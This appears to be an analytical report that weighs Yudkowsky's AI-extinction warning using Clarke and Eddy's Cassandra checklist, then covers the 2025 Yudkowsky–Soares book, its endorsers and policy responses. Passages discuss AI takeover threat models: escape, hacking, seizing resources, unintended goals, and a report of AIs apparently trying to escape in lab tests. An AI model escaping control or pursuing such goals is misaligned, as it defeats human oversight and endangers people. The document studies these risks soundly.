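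They also gave a historical example to support Yudkowsky's point about timing. On September 11, 1933, Ernest Rutherford, perhaps the world's leading nuclear physicist, dismissed the idea of extracting energy from atoms as "moonshine." Leo Szilard conceived the nuclear chain reaction less than a day later.

In his response that November, Etzioni apologized for quoting an anonymous colleague who had likened Bostrom to Donald Trump. He agreed that the press had misrepresented Bostrom's work but said they still differed on many details.

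Dafoe and Russell had the better of the exchange, since an estimate of when superintelligence will arrive doesn't measure how dangerous it will be. But their own figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because it combines outcomes that are "on balance bad" with human extinction, and only 29 of the hundred researchers Bostrom surveyed had replied. The evidence shows a divided profession, rather than the near-unanimity Clarke and Eddy described or the complacency Etzioni described.

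JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government on defense, told the Pentagon that the claimed existential threats from AI "seem at best uninformed," according to MIRI's February newsletter (MIRI, 2017). JASON saw no sign of a revolution in artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of thinking. That assessment looks poor in hindsight, but a defense official who set Yudkowsky's warning aside in 2017 was following technical advice. The Madoff case was different because lawyers there failed to understand an options trader.

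### Yudkowsky's record

Clarke and Eddy stress expertise, and Yudkowsky's is hard to judge. He is self-taught and has no degree. In a conversation with the podcaster Sam Harris that MIRI transcribed, he calls himself a decision theorist and says many other people would place him in artificial intelligence. But the study of how to make a superintelligence safe hardly existed when he took it up, so nobody could have had conventional credentials in it.

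Clarke also says that Cassandras have usually never predicted a disaster before, but Yudkowsky had. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher who worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued in 2022 that Yudkowsky had made dramatic and overconfident predictions about technology at each stage of his career. As a young man, Yudkowsky thought that nanotechnology, machinery built at the scale of molecules, would probably kill everyone within about a decade. Garfinkel found this strikingly similar to Yudkowsky's later forecasts about AI. He also thought that Yudkowsky had been too sure in the 2000s that AI would improve very suddenly, when the arguments for that had large gaps. Clarke and Eddy could have weighed these predictions, since Yudkowsky made them well before 2017.

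Garfinkel had earlier written in *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode* that he no longer found the central argument of *Superintelligence* very compelling but still regarded AI safety as a high priority. He concluded that Yudkowsky's risk estimates deserve no more weight than those of other established researchers. He described the examples in his post as cherry-picked. After a long public discussion, he conceded that he had not defended his conclusion well enough and should have explained how he chose the examples.

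Another researcher objected that we should expect a mixed record from anybody who breaks new ground. He or she added that people with clean records have mostly made no large claims, and that many who once dismissed Yudkowsky had since moved toward his views. Garfinkel answered that a person can be unusually original and still give unreliable probabilities. Both points seem right. An original thinker with a patchy record deserves a careful hearing, and the Coefficient is only meant to identify who deserves one. Yudkowsky's confidence that humanity is doomed still needs independent support.

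The "data driven" factor fits Yudkowsky less well. Markopolos had Madoff's reported returns, and astronomers can count craters and track asteroids, but Yudkowsky was reasoning about how a machine that nobody had built would behave. There was some evidence about the pace of progress, but it was mixed. In the newsletter that reported JASON's view, MIRI also passed on an analysis by the data scientist Sarah Constantin, who found that performance rose at best in proportion to computing power. Deep learning, the method behind most recent advances, had broken the earlier trend in recognizing images and speech, but not in strategy games or language. Such evidence could quickly become outdated. When MIRI (2018) told readers in January that Clarke and Eddy had profiled Yudkowsky, it also reported that Google DeepMind's AlphaZero had rapidly reached superhuman strength at chess and shogi.

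### Scoring the AI warning

Clarke and Eddy end each chapter on a present-day danger with a grid of their ratings for the four groups of factors. A Goodreads reviewer named Miles, who admired the checklist, complained that Clarke and Eddy barely explain how they reached their ratings. The ratings below are this report's, not Clarke and Eddy's, and cover the warning as it stood in 2017.

| Group | Factors that fit | Factors that are doubtful or absent | Rating |
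|---|---|---|---|
| The warning | Response availability, initial occurrence syndrome, magnitude overload, outlandishness | Erroneous consensus, invisible obvious | High |
| The decision-makers | Diffusion of responsibility, complexity mismatch, satisficing | Agenda inertia, ideological response rejection, profiles in cowardice, inability to discern the unusual | Moderate |
| The possible Cassandra | Off-putting personality, orthogonal thinker, questioner, sense of personal responsibility, high anxiety | Proven technical expert, data driven | Moderate |
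| The critics | Scientific reticence, "now is not the time" fallacy | Personal or professional investment, non-expert rejection | Moderate |

Initial occurrence syndrome is the clearest match, because no machine had ever outthought humanity. Outlandishness fits nearly as well. The interviewer in Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins* lists Yudkowsky among smart people who believe "things I find preposterous," next to a geneticist who believes in the resurrection of Jesus. In a talk summarized in MIRI's *February 2017 Newsletter* (2017), the web developer Maciej Cegłowski urged listeners to be doubly skeptical of the extreme claims that follow from the standard assumptions about AI risk. His advice is a sensible rule about what to believe, but Clarke and Eddy's factor concerns how easily people dismiss a claim.

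No agency was responsible for preventing a superintelligence from killing everyone, and few officials could have followed the technical argument. The Obama White House considered the issue in a 2016 report on AI and decided that long-term concerns about superintelligence should have little effect on current policy. Private donors did more, though not on the scale of a national security program. MIRI raised $2.5 million from 341 donors in its 2017 fundraiser.

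Yudkowsky matches five of the seven factors but gets only a moderate rating, because the two he lacks have the most to do with being right. Clarke and Eddy call him "a divisive figure." They say that superintelligence terrifies him and that preventing the disaster is his life's only work. All of that fits their profile of a Cassandra.

McCluskey's ratings for the Madoff warning offer a useful but rough comparison, because a different person scored the AI warning. The AI warning scores higher than the Madoff warning on the warning itself and on the critics, and lower only on the person giving it. But Markopolos was exposing a fraud that already existed, using figures that anyone could check. Yudkowsky's warning scores higher mostly because it is unprecedented, enormous and strange. Those are reasons to expect people to neglect it, but they aren't evidence that it is true.

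The person rating would also change if Clarke and Eddy had chosen someone else, such as Russell. He is a computer science professor at Berkeley and, as Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020) notes, wrote the leading textbook on AI, so he would easily pass the expert test. Like Yudkowsky, he and Dafoe saw the danger in a machine more intelligent than the people who specified its objectives, and they warned that the results might be irreversible. But they claimed only that the risk was real and the problem unsolved. Russell's standing is therefore a reason to take the danger seriously, but it does not support Yudkowsky's further claim that humanity will probably lose.

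## The 2025 endorsement and AI warnings since

Yudkowsky and Soares (2025), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argue that nobody would survive a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods. Engineers train a modern AI rather than writing it line by line, using an automatic process that adjusts the numbers inside the program in response to huge amounts of data. In *Will AI Kill Us All?* (2025), an interview with Jon Bateman for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Soares calls such AIs "grown rather than crafted." Developers understand the training process but not the AI it produces, much as a breeder can raise animals without understanding their DNA, so an AI can end up with goals nobody intended. A superintelligence would use what people need to live for its own purposes, just as builders of a skyscraper destroy an ants' nest without hating ants, and people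 would be too weak to stop it. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that governments must halt the development of superintelligence everywhere.

Yudkowsky still warns of the danger he described for *Warnings*, but his remedy has changed. In 2017 he hoped that researchers would learn to design a friendly AI before anyone built a dangerous one. He and Soares now want development to stop, because training gives developers no reliable way to put the right goals in. Soares told Bateman that he would still like AIs that are "in some sense friendly." The estimated timeline also looks shorter. Yudkowsky gave a range of five to sixty years in 2017, while Soares said in September 2025 that superintelligence could arrive that year or in ten years, and probably within twenty.

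Friendly AI was a task for a few researchers, but a worldwide halt would need treaties, inspections and enforcement. MIRI therefore had good reason to want support from people like Eddy, who know little about machine learning but a lot about how governments respond to threats.

### Whether people would get a second chance

Bateman objected that humans rose to power with no smarter species watching them, whereas people would be studying a new AI and ready to switch it off. Even if it escaped, hacked computers and made money, it might resemble a drug cartel or a terrorist group, which governments already know how to track and attack.

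Soares conceded that people might recover from some early escapes. But he said researchers can learn from a safety method that fails on a weak AI in a laboratory, while they won't get to try again if it fails on an AI that can seize the world's resources. He also doubted that anyone would watch closely enough. People used to assure him that nobody would connect a powerful AI to the internet and that trained gatekeepers would filter its output. Companies then put their AIs online as soon as they could. He said AIs had already appeared to try to escape in lab tests, although they may have been role-playing, and developers carried on.

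The internet story is good evidence that oversight will be sloppier than Bateman assumed. It doesn't settle whether people get only one try, which depends on how much the first AI that could take over differs from the last one that couldn't. If the two are similar, a safety method that worked on the weaker one has a fair chance of working on the stronger one. If ability jumps, perhaps because AIs start designing their successors, earlier tests may provide little information about the stronger one. Soares told Bateman that nobody knows how close such thresholds are, "if they're there at all," which is less confident than the book's title.

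Reviewers at Ethics Unwrapped, an educational program at the University of Texas, found many of the arguments speculative and noted how often Yudkowsky and Soares resort to fairy tales, parables and science fiction, though they accepted that direct evidence about a machine nobody has built is hard to find. They were more persuaded by a chapter on how people play down catastrophic risks, which uses Chernobyl and the *Titanic* as examples. That chapter covers much the same ground as the first half of *Warnings* and shares its weakness of drawing examples from disasters that happened.

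### What Eddy endorsed

Eddy's endorsement exists in three versions with the same ending. He urges people to read the book today, circulate it tomorrow and "Demand the guardrails," and he promises to "keep betting on humanity, but first we must wake up." Only the openings differ:

- In MIRI's announcement, which came out before the book did, he begins, "I wish this wasn't real."
- On the book's website, in *All Praise for If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he begins, "This is our warning."
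- On a sales page for Yudkowsky and Soares's American edition, he begins, "Silicon Valley calls it inevitable. Your survival instinct knows better." He adds that humanity is "funding its own delete key" and describes an "unblinking intelligence" that is "perfectly indifferent."

The website's version was probably abridged from the long one, which also contains the words "this is our warning." In every version Eddy treats the danger as real, and in the longest he plainly means extinction. The word "indifferent" matches Soares's point that a superintelligence would kill people without malice. But Eddy never gives a probability or a date, and he doesn't say whether he shares the authors' near-certainty.

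He also leaves "guardrails" undefined. The word suggests safety rules for companies that keep building, while Yudkowsky and Soares want development to stop. The publisher of their book's Australian edition says that "we must halt development immediately." But Jack Shanahan, the retired general who ran the Pentagon's AI center, uses "global guardrails" in his own endorsement to describe what the book proposes, so Eddy may have meant a halt too. Eddy's scorn for the idea that superintelligence is inevitable supports that reading.

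People who wanted a halt could easily say so, even if they had a background in national security. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, in which its director, Anthony Aguirre, complained that AI developers had never asked humanity whether it agreed to what they were doing. The signers called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence," according to CyberScoop, to last until there was broad scientific consensus that the work could be done safely and strong public support for it. They included Susan Rice, Obama's former national security adviser.

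Eddy's appeal to "survival instinct" is odd given what he told Big Think during the COVID-19 pandemic. He said that people have "130,000-year-old computers stuck between our ears" and make mistakes because they rely on mental shortcuts that no longer work well. The Cassandra Coefficient also favors warnings based on data over those based on hunches. If instinct misleads people about viruses, it is probably a poor guide to superintelligence, which is further from anything our ancestors faced.

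A book endorsement is advertising and isn't expected to contain a forecast, but Eddy's firm, Ergo, writes forecasts for paying members. According to Ergo's *The Flashpoints Forum*, the company assigns a probability to each of a set of scenarios, then watches for "indicators and warnings" that would change the forecast. An endorsement in that style would have told readers how likely Eddy thinks extinction is and what warning signs he would expect to see first.

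### The other security officials

Eddy was one of several former national security officials who endorsed the book, and they differed considerably in how much of it they accepted.

| Endorser | Former post | View of the prediction | What the endorser asks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| R.P. Eddy | Director, National Security Council | Treats the danger as real but gives no probability | "Guardrails" |
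| Jon Wolfsthal | Senior director for arms control, National Security Council | Finds the case for near-certain annihilation "compelling" | Collective action by governments |
| Jack Shanahan | Director, Pentagon's Joint AI Center | Doubts that AI is on course to cause extinction | Prudent steps against the worst case |
| Suzanne Spaulding | Under secretary, Department of Homeland Security | Takes no position | Attention to the issue |
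| Fiona Hill | Senior director, National Security Council | Calls the analysis "chilling" without saying outright that it is right | A step back from "self-annihilation" |

Only Wolfsthal comes close to saying that he agrees with the prediction. Even his view is slightly unclear, because he writes about "superhuman AI" in MIRI's announcement and about artificial general intelligence on the book's website. The latter term usually means AI that roughly matches humans, so a claim that it would almost certainly kill everyone goes further than Yudkowsky and Soares do. He probably didn't intend the difference.

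Shanahan admits that his doubts about the prediction "may reflect a failure of imagination on my part," using a phrase that the 9/11 Commission made famous, and he supports precautions anyway. That is close to what Clarke and Eddy ask of officials who find a warning hard to believe. But he is also the only one of the five who had run an AI organization. By the standard of proven technical expertise that Eddy described to Altucher, Shanahan's doubts should count for more than the other four's opinions of the prediction.

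The other officials have other relevant expertise. Wolfsthal, for example, is well placed to judge whether rival countries could check that everyone was obeying a ban, though he doesn't discuss this in his endorsement.

MIRI chose whom to ask and which replies to print. One commenter on the announcement objected that praise gathered this way was filtered evidence. The praise still has some value, but how much depends on how many people MIRI approached. Five endorsements would be much stronger evidence if MIRI had asked ten people than if it had asked five hundred, and MIRI didn't give the number in its announcement.

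One of the people who had sent out advance copies replied to the commenter that there hadn't been many, and that most went to people whose views on AI the team didn't know well. The sender had expected Shanahan and Spaulding to disagree strongly with the book and Eddy to agree with it, and was surprised only that Eddy would say so in print. MIRI had a fair idea of what Eddy would think, so his support is weaker evidence than Shanahan's partial support.

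An endorser may also reject the book's main claim. Bruce Schneier, a computer security expert, called the book "sober," but had written on his blog in 2023 that he did not think AI posed a risk of human extinction.

MIRI reports that many members of Congress, executive branch officials and their staff declined to comment publicly, often after praising the book in private. Yudkowsky gave a likely reason to Albergotti (2025) in *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast*: "Humans have a long history of not wanting to sound alarmist." Some of the private praise may have been politeness, and MIRI is the only source for it. Still, serving officials risk more by speaking than former ones do, so the printed list probably understates how much sympathy the warning had in Washington, though it is weak evidence of whether the warning is true.

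### Eddy's other statements on AI

Eddy seems to have pressed for the AI chapter in *Warnings*. Clarke told Big Think that he had not considered AI a problem, since anyone can unplug a computer that misbehaves. Eddy changed Clarke's mind by asking who was worried about it. Those worried included Bill Gates, Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking. Clarke agreed that if such people were concerned, he and Eddy should look for the expert behind the warning, and they found Yudkowsky.

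This suggests that Eddy took the danger seriously eight years before he endorsed the book. It also shows a weakness in how the two men chose their subject. Clarke says Eddy pointed him to people who were "generally concerned", not to AI experts. Famous people who are worried are a reasonable place to start looking for a warning, but they can't establish that it is sound. Neither can most of the people named on the back of the 2025 book.

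Apart from the endorsement, public statements by Eddy on AI risk from 2018 to 2026 are hard to find. In the pandemic interview, AI comes up only as the subject of a chapter in the book. Ergo's forecasts go to a private membership of executives, investors and officials, so Eddy may have told clients more than he has told the public. He has not said publicly whether he has reapplied the checklist to Yudkowsky's warning, although the evidence about AI has changed greatly since 2017.

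### Heeding or satisficing

In Clarke and Eddy's account, people must hear a warning, believe it and act on it. By late 2025 many people had heard the warning about AI. The book was a *New York Times* bestseller, and in a poll published with the October statement just 5% of respondents favored developing AI without regulation, according to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*. But the people best able to act were not convinced. Transformer also reported that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had recently dismissed the "existential risk" of AI.

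Public attention then faded. In March 2026, *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?*, from the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, said the public had moved on to using AI for work, school and children's birthday parties.

Many AI researchers take the danger more seriously than Kratsios does. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed more than 2,700 AI researchers in 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. That is far below Yudkowsky and Soares's near-certainty, but high for a disaster on that scale. By Eddy's standard, these researchers are also more credible than most of the officials in the table above, although knowing how to build AI doesn't make anyone good at forecasting its effects.

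Some people suspect that such warnings are self-serving. In Amanpour and Company's *Doom Trolling* (2026), the computer scientist Cal Newport called AI leaders' talk of catastrophe misleading. It is fair to suspect chief executives, who may gain from making their products sound powerful. But that motive doesn't explain why academic researchers share the worry, or why Yudkowsky was warning about the danger long before these companies existed.

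In May 2024, before the book came out, sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, agreed at a summit in Seoul to define levels of risk they would not tolerate. They also agreed not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those levels. As written, this is more than satisficing, because it commits a company to stop in some circumstances. But the promise is voluntary, and each company chooses its own limits.

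Governments promised less in the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, accepted that the most capable AI models could do catastrophic harm. They agreed to study the risks together but set no limits on what anyone could build. This looks like satisficing, because the signers didn't agree on any finding that would oblige them to stop a project.

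UN Secretary-General António Guterres has called for international oversight of AI. This would be a serious response if it set limits that countries could enforce, but not if it produced only another declaration like Bletchley's.

None of these measures would prevent anyone from building a superintelligence. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, they are far too small, and the two men's warning is still unheeded in Clarke and Eddy's sense. But people disagree about the size of the threat, and therefore about whether the measures are too small.

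In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by contrast, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did, because people and organizations change slowly. They are skeptical of predictions that a superintelligence will escape human control. They argue that policy should aim mainly at resilience, and that drastic attempts to restrict the technology could make things worse. On that view, joint study of the risks is a modest but appropriate start, and a government could heed the evidence about AI without imposing a halt.

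Their argument is strongest for harms that spread through workplaces, schools and public agencies, where slow adoption gives people time to notice and correct mistakes. It is weaker against the scenario in the 2025 book, in which a superintelligence acts on its own without waiting for organizations to adopt it. Soares's story about the internet also counts against their argument, since companies connected their AIs to it quickly.
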